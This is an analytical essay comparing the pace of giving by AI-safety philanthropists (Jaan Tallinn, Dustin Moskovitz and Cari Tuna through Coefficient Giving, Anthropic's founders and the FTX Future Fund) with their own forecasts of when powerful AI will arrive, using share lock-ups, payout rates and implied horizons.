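When Tallinn can sell his Anthropic shares depends on the size of his stake. Employees and directors could sell up to 10% of their locked shares immediately, and Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that investors with less than 0.5% of the company can start selling on 15 December 2026. Certain holders above 0.5% face restrictions of up to 365 days, with some earlier windows for selling. Tallinn, with 1.15%, is probably one of them, although "certain" suggests that some large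 holders may be exempt.

Under the prospectus, Anthropic's founders and some others who signed the same agreement can transfer up to 29% of their locked shares after the first-quarter 2027 results, or by 17 May 2027 at the latest. If Tallinn has similar terms, he could sell shares worth about $4.5 billion at the offer price that spring. Otherwise he may have to wait until November 2027.

The lock-up doesn't explain his giving before the listing, when the shares were harder to sell because they were private. But Sloan notes that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's chair, took part in tender offers in June 2025 and April 2026, in which buyers offered to purchase shares from existing holders. It is unclear whether outside investors such as Tallinn could take part. If they could, he chose to keep shares that might have paid for more grants in 2025 and 2026, and would have gained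 a great deal by waiting, at least on paper.

### How long the money would last

In 2024 Tallinn appeared to be giving quickly. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev valued his assets that year at €474 million, or roughly $510 million, and he gave a tenth of that, $51 million, in grants. This is twice the pace of an ordinary American foundation, and it would have used up his fortune in ten years if his assets earned nothing. A donor who thought AGI was about a decade away could easily have defended that pace.

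Äripäev's estimate of his wealth was almost certainly too low. His Anthropic stake alone was worth about $560 million at the early 2024 share price, which was more than the newspaper's figure for everything he owned. Äripäev couldn't have known this, since Tallinn hadn't disclosed the stake. In September 2025, after a funding round valued Anthropic at $183 billion, Äripäev's *Tehisintellekti plahvatuslik tõus võis teha Jaan Tallinnast Eesti neljanda miljardäri* (2025) suggested that even a small holding could be worth billions and that he might have become a billionaire. Tallinn told the paper that several rounds since 2021 had diluted his share considerably. This was true, but the rising share price had added far more to the value of his stake than dilution had taken away.

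The value of the rest of his wealth in 2024 is harder to estimate. If his other holdings were already worth the $1.4 billion they appear to be worth now, his fortune was about $2 billion, roughly four times Äripäev's estimate, and the implied horizon was 39 years instead of ten. They were probably worth less, since his stake in the rocket company SpaceX, for one, has grown considerably. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site whose figures are rough, puts the fortune at about $900 million, which would imply a horizon of 18 years.

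The next table shows different measures of his wealth divided by the $51 million he gave in 2024, the last year for which he published a total.

| Wealth counted | Amount | 2024 grants as a share | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Äripäev's estimate for 2024 | $0.51 billion | 10% | 10 years |
| Anthropic shares alone, early 2024 | $0.56 billion | 9% | 11 years |
| Those shares plus $1.4 billion of other assets | $2.0 billion | 2.6% | 39 years |
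| Whole fortune at the offer price, November 2026 | $17 billion | 0.3% | 333 years |
| Everything except the Anthropic shares, November 2026 | $1.4 billion | 3.6% | 27 years |

The 333-year figure comes from dividing Tallinn's fortune as of a week ago by his annual giving from two years ago, so it reflects how much his situation has changed rather than how he has behaved. But newer figures for his giving wouldn't help much. If he gives away $100 million in 2026, about twice the most he is known to have given in a year, he would still need 170 years at that pace to give away his fortune. All the grants he made under his five-year pledge total less than 1% of what he now owns.

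Tallinn would need to grant about $2.4 billion a year to give away $17 billion by 2033, the median date for AGI among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026. With Toby Ord's later median of 2038, he would need to grant about $1.4 billion a year. Both figures assume that the money earns nothing. At a 5% return, his fortune would grow by $850 million a year, more than sixteen times his 2024 grants. His present pace is too slow for either date, whichever is closer to his own view. He hasn't promised to give everything away, but he would still fall far short if the target were halved.

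The fairer test for this year counts only the wealth Tallinn can sell. Leaving out his Anthropic shares shortens the horizon from 333 years to about 27, so the lock-up accounts for most of the gap. The true horizon is probably shorter still, because much of the remaining $1.4 billion may be just as hard to sell. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he has put more than $100 million into over a hundred start-ups, and many of those shares are presumably still private. Ámbito values his indirect holding in SpaceX, which listed in June 2026, at perhaps more than $400 million. If he could sell only that holding, giving $51 million a year would use it up in eight years, which fits a median of 2033 reasonably well.

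This defence of his current pace may weaken by mid-May 2027. If Tallinn can sell 29% of his Anthropic shares by then, and if they are still worth $83 each, his saleable wealth could reach about $5.9 billion before tax. At his 2024 rate of giving, that would last 116 years. To spend it in seven years, he would have to grant more than $800 million a year, over five times the total for all five years of his pledge. CzechCrunch reports that he has not yet said what he will do with the new money.

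## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's plan to give within their lifetimes

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna intend to give away nearly all their money before they die, whereas Tallinn has not stated a deadline. Their plan is stricter than the Giving Pledge they signed in 2010, which they could keep by leaving half their money to charity in their wills. In the pledge letter that Coacci quotes, they promised "both urgency and mindfulness" but set no date.

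The couple have kept to the lifetime goal. After stock markets fell in 2022, Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* confirmed that its main donors still planned to give away "virtually all of their wealth within their lifetimes". By late 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they wanted to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they could, but were finding it hard because it kept growing.

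Moskovitz is 42 and Tuna is about a year younger. If one of them lives to about 87, their plan to give within their lifetimes runs until 2071. That is 38 years after the median AGI date in the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, and 26 years after the latest date any respondent gave. If the couple spread their giving evenly over that period, they would have given away about a sixth of the money by the median date of 2033, so they could keep their promise and still hold most of their fortune when AGI arrived.

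### From 5% a year to "peak giving"

Neither the couple nor their advisers are known to have named a year when giving will peak or end. They originally tied the increase in giving to how good the advisers were at finding grants. In an early post on the GiveWell blog, the team that became Open Philanthropy expected to reach "peak giving" once it had enough staff and experience, and then to recommend grants fast enough to use up the whole amount within the couple's lifetimes.

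Until then, the team budgeted 5% of the available capital each year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs Later 2016 Update*. It would recommend a grant only if it seemed better than giving the same money in cash to some of the poorest people in the world, so the 5% was a ceiling. It left room to give much more than the couple had given the year before. A case study by Arrillaga-Andreessen (2015) describes the same plan as tens of millions of dollars a year for several years, then hundreds of millions.

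This is a reasonable way to learn a difficult job, but it doesn't depend on when AGI will come. A donor who thought AGI was ten years away would have to decide how many of those years she could spend learning.

Open Philanthropy's plans for 2022 contained the most precise targets. It had recommended about $400 million of grants in 2021, and aimed to double that to roughly $800 million in 2022 and triple it to roughly $1.2 billion by 2025. Then the market fell and, according to Open Philanthropy, the available money dropped by half before recovering half of the loss. Midway through 2022, it became more selective about global health grants and gave up on doubling, but it still recommended more than $650 million that year.

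Giving continued to rise, to more than $750 million in 2023, as chief executive Alexander Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024). The assets had fallen by half, then partly recovered to a quarter below their value before the fall. Giving had nearly doubled over the same period, so the payout rate had risen about two and a half times. Open Philanthropy had planned an even steeper rise before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the increase can't simply be credited to ChatGPT.

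Giving then probably dipped. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports over $1 billion for 2025, an increase of more than 50%, which puts 2024 at around $700 million. The 2025 total fell somewhat short of the old target of tripling. About $800 million of it came from the couple and more than $200 million from other donors.

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending needed to spend all its founders' money within their lifetimes. A year later he described the foundation as "eager to accelerate" and was preparing for larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

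### Who sets the pace

Good Ventures, which pays out the couple's money, has said it has no full-time staff and relies on research by Coefficient and GiveWell. In practice, the couple can't give away a billion dollars a year unless someone else has chosen where it should go.

The advisers at Open Philanthropy can't set the pace by themselves either, because Good Ventures has to agree. In March 2025, Berger called it a central and open question whether they should advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" because timelines seemed to have shortened. The answer depended largely on whether his staff could find projects able to use the money quickly and well.

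The two organisations also share leaders. Tuna chairs Coefficient, and Moskovitz has a seat on its board. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 that his vote wasn't controlling, and that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors. Other donors' share of the money is growing slowly, from about 15% in 2024 to about 20% in 2025.

If the pace is too slow, both the couple and their advisers may be responsible. The couple can also get advice from others, as Moskovitz did when he gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026.

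### How fast the money is going

In November 2025, Coacci put the couple's giving for the year at more than $600 million, or about 3% of their fortune of about $20 billion. Without investment returns, the fortune would last about 33 years at that pace, until the couple were in their mid-seventies. If it earned 3% a year, the returns would cover the grants indefinitely.

Giving $600 million a year may be too slow even for the lifetime plan. To use up $20 billion in equal yearly amounts over 45 years, Moskovitz and Tuna would have to give about $440 million a year if the money earned nothing, $810 million if it earned 3% a year and $1.1 billion if it earned 5%. At $600 million a year, they would finish in time only if their investments returned less than about 1.5% a year. They could give less now and more later, which was the idea behind peak giving.

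Assuming a 5% return, Moskovitz and Tuna would need to give about $3.4 billion a year to finish their giving by 2033, more than five times what they gave. To finish by 2038, Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI, they would need to give about $2.2 billion a year.

The $600 million is probably an underestimate, since Coefficient's figures suggest about $800 million. Forbes India gives the lower number as the total for fiscal 2025, which may not match the calendar year, and Coefficient may be counting grants it has promised but not yet paid.

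The estimate of the fortune is less likely to be far off. Forbes counted $11 billion as Moskovitz's own, about $10 billion in Good Ventures, and an unstated amount in donor-advised funds. Because it listed the foundation's money separately from his, adding the two counts nothing twice, except possibly the couple's Anthropic shares. The unnamed nonprofit that holds those shares could be Good Ventures or one of the donor-advised funds.

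The transfer of the Anthropic shares is well supported, since Tuna told Forbes that they wanted to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". But the usual $500 million figure is misleading, because Forbes estimated the shares' value in mid-November and the couple had moved them in early 2025. By late summer, Anthropic's share price had risen to about two and a half times its early-2025 level. If Forbes used the late-summer price, the stake was worth only about $200 million when they gave it away.

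At the November 2026 offer price, the same shares would be worth about $2.9 billion, which fits the New York Times article that Jacobine excerpted.

The possible double counting changes the total by only $0.5 billion. If the $21 billion already included the stake, the fortune has grown by $2.4 billion to $23.4 billion; if it didn't, the fortune is $23.9 billion. Both figures assume that the couple's other assets have kept their value since late 2025, and nobody has published a full estimate for 2026.

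Giving has grown much faster than that. Coefficient is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). If the couple are again supplying about 80% of the money, their share is about $1.6 billion.

| Giving counted | Wealth counted | Payout rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion, press figure for fiscal 2025 | $21 billion | 2.9% | 35 years |
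| $0.8 billion, their part of Coefficient's 2025 total | $21 billion | 3.8% | 26 years |
| $0.8 billion, the same | Foundation only, $10 billion | 8% | 13 years |
| $1.6 billion, estimated part of Coefficient's 2026 total | $23.4 billion | 6.8% | 15 years |

On these figures, the couple's giving doubled in a year while their fortune grew by about a tenth, so nearly all of the increase came from giving away a larger share of the fortune. The estimate could be wrong if other donors are giving more of the $2 billion than assumed, but it shows the clearest acceleration in any of the couple's records. It came soon after Moskovitz called himself a short-timelines person.

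The couple are still not giving fast enough to finish by either benchmark date. With a 5% return, giving away $23.4 billion would take about $4 billion a year over seven years or $2.6 billion a year over twelve. They are giving about 40% of the first amount and 60% of the second. Tallinn's known giving is a few percent of what he would need to give, though he can't yet sell most of his shares.

This deadline applies to all of their giving only if they expect AGI to make money useless. Moskovitz may think it could, since he told Stratechery he didn't know "if there's still capitalism" far enough into a future with very powerful AI.

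### AI safety's share of the grants

For most of their time as donors, the couple gave only a small part of their money to AI safety. They gave $1 million to the Future of Life Institute about a decade ago and $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, but global health has received the largest share of their giving. A third-party count in Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) puts AI safety at about $336 million out of $2.8 billion between 2017 and 2024, or 12%.

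Coefficient's own figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). They begin in 2024 and cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The totals come from Berger's letters and Smith's interview with him.

| Year | All giving through Coefficient | AI safety | AI share | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
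| 2024 | About $700 million | $168 million | 24% | $30 million |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | About a third | $65 million |
| 2026 | About $2 billion (projected) | Over $1 billion (projected) | About half | Over $150 million by September |

The only figure for 2023 is $46 million, again from a third-party count on Longterm Wiki. That would be about 6% of the year's giving, but it can't be used to measure how much AI spending rose in 2024, because the count may cover less than Coefficient's does. The definition made a large difference in 2024, when Coefficient spent $46 million on technical safety research, little more than a quarter of its wider AI total.

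Between 2024 and 2026, AI giving grew about sixfold. We can split this into two parts:

change in AI giving (× 6) ≈ change in all giving (× 2.9) × change in the AI share (× 2.1)

So the couple's advisers have both sped up the giving and moved a larger share of it to AI. If the AI share had stayed at 24%, the larger budget would still have raised AI giving to about $480 million.

The AI share did rise after the staff's timelines shortened, but with a long delay. Ajeya Cotra brought her median date forward by ten years in 2022 and ran Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants until 2024. But Berger wrote in March 2025 that spending on them had been "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with earlier grants, and admitted that the organisation hadn't noticed quickly enough how better AI models were making safety research more productive. Cotra's shorter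 timeline evidently wasn't enough to speed up the grants.

The fall in assets may have changed priorities as much as any forecast did. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* links the expansion of work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI and engineered pandemics, to the financial upheaval of the previous two years. Global health had the most funding to lose, because Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, had set aside $350 million for those charities, more than half of that year's grants. The commitment for the next three years combined was smaller, as the title of GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy’s 2023-2025 funding of $300 million* indicates. AI's share of grants could therefore have risen even if AI funding had not.

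That doesn't explain 2026, when the other causes were growing too. Klemin's *Monthly Newsletter* (2026) announced another $175 million for GiveWell, about twice what its recommended charities had received in 2024, and Coefficient was also expanding its work on farm animals. AI safety's share of the total still rose from about a third to half.

The timing fits a change of mind about AGI. In March 2026 Berger wrote that people with short timelines had made much better predictions than he had, and that his senior colleagues were paying more attention to the possibility that those people were right. Each year he had expected progress to slow, and it hadn't. But he warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping to start new organisations takes a lot of staff time at first. By September the head of AI and biosecurity grants, whose timeline had also shortened, expected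 to commit almost three times as much as in 2025. Her team committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

She gave a second reason for speed that would hold even if AGI were far off. Coefficient expects a wave of new donors, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. She also thought most of the work would be worth doing under long timelines. Coefficient has a separate team, led by Claire Zabel, to decide what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years, while its other AI teams spread their grants across a range of possible arrival dates.

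The changes in procedure are harder to attribute to a bigger budget, because donors who merely had more money could have kept the old process and made larger grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The team approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after first speaking with him. He is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety.

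However, the 2026 figures are commitments, and recipients will spend some of the money much later. The commitments include $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI is to get $68 million over three. If Coefficient counts all three commitments in full, they make up almost $300 million of the year's total. A median AGI date of 2033 leaves time to spend the money, but the 2026 payout rate would be lower if it included only grants already paid.

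Outsiders can't easily check any of these numbers grant by grant. Coefficient's public database has generally left out grants funded by other donors, and in 2025 Berger said the organisation might retire the database. The couple's share of the AI money is therefore unknown, and it could be lower than their share of the total if the new donors care mostly about AI.

### The causes they dropped in 2024

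In June 2024, while the couple were still increasing their giving, their foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that their advisers wanted to fund and would not enter new ones by default. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, probably under $40 million. Good Ventures stressed that the decision was its own and not Open Philanthropy's, and accepted that it was very likely leaving significant opportunities unfunded.

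Good Ventures didn't publish a list of the areas it was leaving. Berger named research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern as one area it wouldn't fund, and people in the field reported that it was also leaving wild animal welfare and work on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects. The overall farm animal budget stayed the same. Rethink Priorities had relied on this money for much of its recent work. A participant in the forum discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* wrote that another donor had taken over funding for its insect programme through 2026, but that its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

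The official reason was that the couple had stretched themselves too thin, because each new cause took time and energy they hadn't planned for. Moskovitz gave more detail in a long argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought the dropped causes were all valuable "in expectation", but grants also took "energy, attention, stress, political influence", and these limited him more than money did.

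Moskovitz cited Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco, as an example of the problem. In 2019 the couple had funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. Many people in the city then blamed Moskovitz for Boudin, although he hadn't voted for him, and a public correction helped only a little. He doubted that giving money to an independent fund and letting it choose the grants would solve the problem, because the public would still hold him responsible for whatever the fund supported.

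His sharpest critic was Oliver Habryka, who had helped develop the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process and whose organisation, Lightcone, runs the discussion site LessWrong. Habryka suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the couple didn't believe in these causes and that Open Philanthropy lacked the time to persuade them. He also thought the couple wanted to avoid anything that might embarrass them. He had a stake in the dispute, since Open Philanthropy had stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong.

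Moskovitz accepted part of this. He was worried about reputation, including that of other people working on AI safety. He argued that research on digital minds could lead the public to think that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. But he objected when readers reduced his whole explanation to public relations. He gave the example of insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time and still wasn't convinced should take money and attention from chickens, cows and pigs.

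Habryka mainly argued that dropping the strangest causes would hurt the field. He wrote that people who plan to build and control artificial minds ought to ask whether those minds matter morally. He also believed that a willingness to follow strange arguments had attracted other large donors, including Tallinn, and that dropping these causes would drive such donors away. He expected staff at Open Philanthropy and its grantees to start avoiding ideas that might displease the couple, even where no rule required it. Another participant agreed, saying that hardly anybody would have funded work on shrimp if the movement had worried about looking odd.

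Moskovitz replied that Habryka could treat the episode as evidence of how these ideas looked to people he wanted to persuade, instead of assuming those people were wrong. He hoped other donors would take on the dropped causes, and said he would welcome less influence over the field. But he wanted control over what his own money paid for, because he didn't want to discover again that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. Berger agreed that his grantmakers would face more constraints.

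Habryka was persuasive about the chilling effect, and Moskovitz acknowledged that there seemed to be one, though he hadn't intended it. Moskovitz had the stronger argument about who should decide, since promising to give money away within your lifetime doesn't oblige you to accept every recommendation. Neither man argued about how fast the couple should give.

The dispute does show that their attention can limit their giving, though it limits how many causes they fund much more than how much they give. A new cause may take weeks of reading and years of defending the choice, while doubling a grant to a trusted group takes little of either. Coefficient's recent growth fits this pattern. It made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026, and many of the largest went to organisations it already knew.

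Good Ventures partly reversed the withdrawal in October 2025, when Berger announced that it was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of grants in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas. Moskovitz had stepped down as Asana's chief executive earlier that year and had more time to look into unfamiliar causes, but neither he nor Berger is known to have given that as the reason.

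## Anthropic's founders and the FTX Future Fund as comparisons

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that lasted less than a year, both published forecasts of when very powerful AI would arrive. Their giving is therefore easier to compare with their beliefs than Tallinn's or Moskovitz's. Tallinn's only known dated forecast is fifteen years old, and Moskovitz hasn't named a year.

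### What Amodei expects

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be considerably further off. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. This is a higher bar than many definitions of AGI, because an AI could do most office jobs without being that intelligent. But powerful AI doesn't need a body, whereas the February 2026 survey of safety leaders counted physical jobs too.

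Amodei sees "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and "a very strong chance" in the next few. In the same essay, he suspects it will take much less than five years. He therefore seems to think powerful AI is likely before 2031, and his median is probably earlier than the safety leaders' median of 2033.

He allows that he could be wrong. In an earlier interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post, he gave a 20–25% chance that AI models would stop improving within two years. The near end of his range has also moved since 2024, when he wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. He offered that date only as a possibility, so it isn't a failed prediction, but the far end of his range is the fairer test of his giving. He also has a commercial interest in the forecast, because Anthropic is worth more if investors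 expect AI to improve quickly.

The forecast is Dario Amodei's alone. He writes "we" about the pledge that Anthropic's seven co-founders have made, but "I" about when powerful AI will arrive. The other six are Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They may well agree with him, since they left other jobs to start the company with him, but the essay isn't evidence of that. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, published Open Philanthropy's forecast in 2016, but that isn't evidence of her timeline either.

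### A pledge without a date

The same essay announced that all seven co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) cites a Forbes estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which made the pledge worth about $21 billion that month. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November, the pledge was worth more than five times as much.

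The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. For the November dates, the table multiplies that number by the share price on each date. The two earlier rows use Forbes's estimates of the founders' wealth, the later one as reported by the wealth magazine Spear's.

| Date | Founders' combined wealth or shares ($ billion) | 80% of it ($ billion) |
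|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 26 | 21 |
| Mid-2026 | 109 | 87 |
| Offer price, 18 November | 140 | 112 |
| First trade, 19 November | 188 | 151 |
| Low on 24 November | 135 | 108 |

Press reports of $112 billion and $150 billion therefore describe the same promise at different share prices. Pledging a fixed percentage has an advantage over pledging a fixed sum, because the amount owed rises with the founders' wealth.

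Anthropic's prospectus repeats the promise but, World Journal reports, describes it as voluntary, revocable and not legally binding. The founders haven't decided when they will give or who will receive the money. The pledge in the prospectus is for 80% of their personal Anthropic equity, which is slightly narrower than the essay's 80% of their wealth, though for now the two must be nearly the same.

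A founder could fulfill the promise by moving 80% of their shares into a private foundation or donor-advised fund, even if no operating charity had received anything yet.

None of the $112 billion is known to have reached a charity. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), published ten days after the listing, reported that the founders had not distributed any money. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

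Some of the founders have probably been giving on a smaller scale for years. Takvim notes that Amodei was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He joined in 2010, as a student. Brown and Clark have also signed the pledge. These pledges make it more believable that the founders intend to give, but nobody has published how much they have given in total.

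The founders have had little chance to give away listed shares. By mid-May 2027, they may be able to transfer up to 29% of their locked shares, or about $41 billion at the offer price. How much they give that summer will be much better evidence of urgency than anything they could have done in November.

Fear of losing control of Anthropic won't be a good reason for its founders to delay giving. According to World Journal, they jointly control 50.1% of the votes through a special class of share. Each founder keeps a say in those votes as long as he or she holds 2% of the ordinary shares owned at the listing, and so could give away the other 98% without losing that say.

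### What Amodei's forecast would imply

To give away $112 billion within five years, Amodei and his co-founders would have to give about $22 billion a year, even if their shares never rose again. Fortune (2025) reported that the Gates Foundation, the largest private foundation in the world, plans to spend $10 billion a year until 2045 and then close. Anyone can check whether the foundation is keeping up because Bill Gates's promise includes a yearly amount and an end date, which the founders' promise lacks.

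The founders may not want to spend the money before powerful AI arrives, though. Amodei mentions the pledge in a passage about AI putting people out of work and concentrating wealth, and he argues that rich people have an obligation to help with both problems. If the money is for workers who lose their jobs to AI, the need will be greatest after powerful AI exists. A founder with that aim could expect powerful AI in 2028 and still reasonably hold most of the money in 2029.

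That reading allows for a delay of several years, but not decades. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he describes philanthropy and his other proposals as ways to buy time during a transition. Money that arrives in 2050 would come too late for that transition. He also wants a much larger role for government and taxation, so he isn't relying on the founders' gifts to solve the problem.

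Anthropic has made promises of its own, which don't count towards the 80%. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). That would be about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation reported when the shares began trading. Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, and early hires could get three shares donated for every one they gave. Olson reports that about half the staff take part. Adding these sums to the founders' pledge would raise the total but wouldn't show that any founder was in a hurry to give.

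### The pace inside the projections

Several forecasters have estimated how much AI wealth will go to charity each year. Every such estimate contains an assumption about pace.

Spear's cites an estimate by The Economist that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings could unlock $430 billion for charity. At The Economist's figure of $20.5 billion a year, giving away that total would take about 21 years. The yearly amount is 4.8% of the total, about the pace of a foundation with no plan to close.

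The most widely discussed estimate assumes twice that pace. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026), head of public goods at Stripe, counted the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, then worth about $220 billion, along with the Anthropic founders' pledge and the company's matching programme for staff. She arrived at $370 billion of new charitable assets and assumed that donors would spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion. The upper end of her range is $100 billion a year, which would require about $1 trillion in assets at the same rate, or spending 27% of the $370 billion every year.

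In a July conversation published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, started from about $400 billion in assets. He thought giving 10% a year was "not a crazy assumption", which comes to $40 billion a year. But he stressed that possible outcomes ranged very widely, because the assets depend on the value of two volatile companies and nobody knows how quickly the giving will start. Stan (2026) adds in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger was describing a model's projection, not a commitment by any donor.

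Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the same conversation, doubted the 10%. He said that even rich donors in earlier waves of new wealth gave only about 1–1.5% a year. This is probably a share of their total wealth, since foundations have to pay out more than that. The last row of the table applies his rate to Berger's assets. The Forbes estimate comes from Fortune (2026).

| Projection | Assets ($ billion) | Yearly giving ($ billion) | Payout rate | Implied horizon | Left after 5 years |
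|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 430 | 20.5 | 4.8% | 21 years | 76% |
| Forbes | 300 | 30 | 10% | 10 years | 50% |
| Ransohoff, lower figure | 370 | 37 | 10% | 10 years | 50% |
| Berger | 400 | 40 | 10% | 10 years | 50% |
| Past giving rates, according to Reich | 400 | 4–6 | 1–1.5% | 67–100 years | 93–95% |

The last column assumes equal yearly gifts and no investment returns. Even the fast projections would leave half the money unspent at the end of 2031, when Amodei thinks powerful AI will very likely exist. They come closer to suiting a donor who shares the safety leaders' median forecast of 2033, since 30% would be left after seven years.

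The 10% also looks high for the largest single holder, the OpenAI Foundation. Berger attributed roughly half of the money to it and expects it to become an ordinary private foundation with a 5% minimum annual payout. If it pays out only that minimum, the Anthropic donors would have to give 15% a year to bring the average up to 10%. According to Reich, the foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. That is less than half a percent of its stake in OpenAI, though it is only the first year.

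In an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, argues that AI donors have more reason to hurry than earlier generations did because AI wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" and "really transformative promise". But he thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" so far.

The Giving Pledge's record supports the doubt. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies finding that the combined wealth of the original American signatories grew by 283% over fifteen years. Much of what they gave went into private foundations, and many signatories' wealth grew faster than their giving.

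Reich makes an argument similar to Soskis's, but about AI donors in particular. He argues that if AGI brings abundance in ten or twenty years, charity will have fewer problems left to solve, so the money is worth more now. He said that people at Anthropic with "the courage of their convictions" would give quickly, and to working charities instead of leaving the money in donor-advised funds.

Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides such funds to Anthropic's staff, told the Associated Press that people working in AI "are giving now". He has a business interest in saying so, and a gift to a Daffy account isn't yet a grant. Ben Morton Wright, a consultant to wealthy donors, told Spear's before the listing that he wasn't seeing hard evidence of billions being committed.

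### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety and pandemic preparedness among its main interests. The fund said it would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle distribute up to $1 billion.

The FTX Future Fund moved quickly. It gave more than a hundred people outside its staff budgets to grant at their own discretion, which it called regranting. At the end of June, four months after opening, the fund reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, already above its minimum for the year. By September the total was about $160 million.

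That month the fund also published its AGI timeline when it announced a competition called the AI Worldview Prize. It put the probability of AGI at 20% by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100. If AGI were developed by 2070, the fund estimated a 15% chance that loss of control would lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe. It offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed these numbers.

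The fund defined AGI as AI that transforms the world as much as cheap systems able to replace any human worker would. This demanding definition helps explain the late dates. If the probability of AGI rose steadily between 2043 and 2100, it would pass 50% around 2086.

The Future Fund, the grantmaker with the greatest reputation for haste, had a far longer timeline than Amodei. Its staff had other reasons to move fast, since they were testing ways to find good projects and worried about pandemics, which could come at any time. Bankman-Fried may also have held different probabilities from the fund's.

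The Future Fund gave slowly relative to Bankman-Fried's supposed fortune, which Forbes put at $24 billion in the spring of 2022. The fund committed $160 million, or 0.7% of that. At $160 million a year, giving away the whole fortune would have taken 150 years. At $1 billion a year, it would have taken 24 years, until about 2046, which fits the fund's own timeline quite well. That same spring, FTX and its sister trading firm invested about $500 million in Anthropic, three times what the Future Fund committed to all its grantees.

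### When the money disappeared

FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks after the fund published its timeline. The fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning grantees that the fund probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and he received a 25-year prison sentence. Much of his apparent wealth had rested on FTX customers' money.

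Grantees that were waiting for payment had to find other money or cut their plans. Open Philanthropy invited those working on long-term risks to apply to it for funding. Grantees that had already received money could also lose it, because the bankruptcy estate could try to recover it for FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist organisations, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything its British and American arms had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

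The $160 million can't be counted as money paid in a payout calculation because it was a total of commitments. Some of that money never left the fund, and some went back to the estate. Coefficient's large commitments for 2026 are much safer, but their recipients also depend on the donor's solvency until the money arrives.

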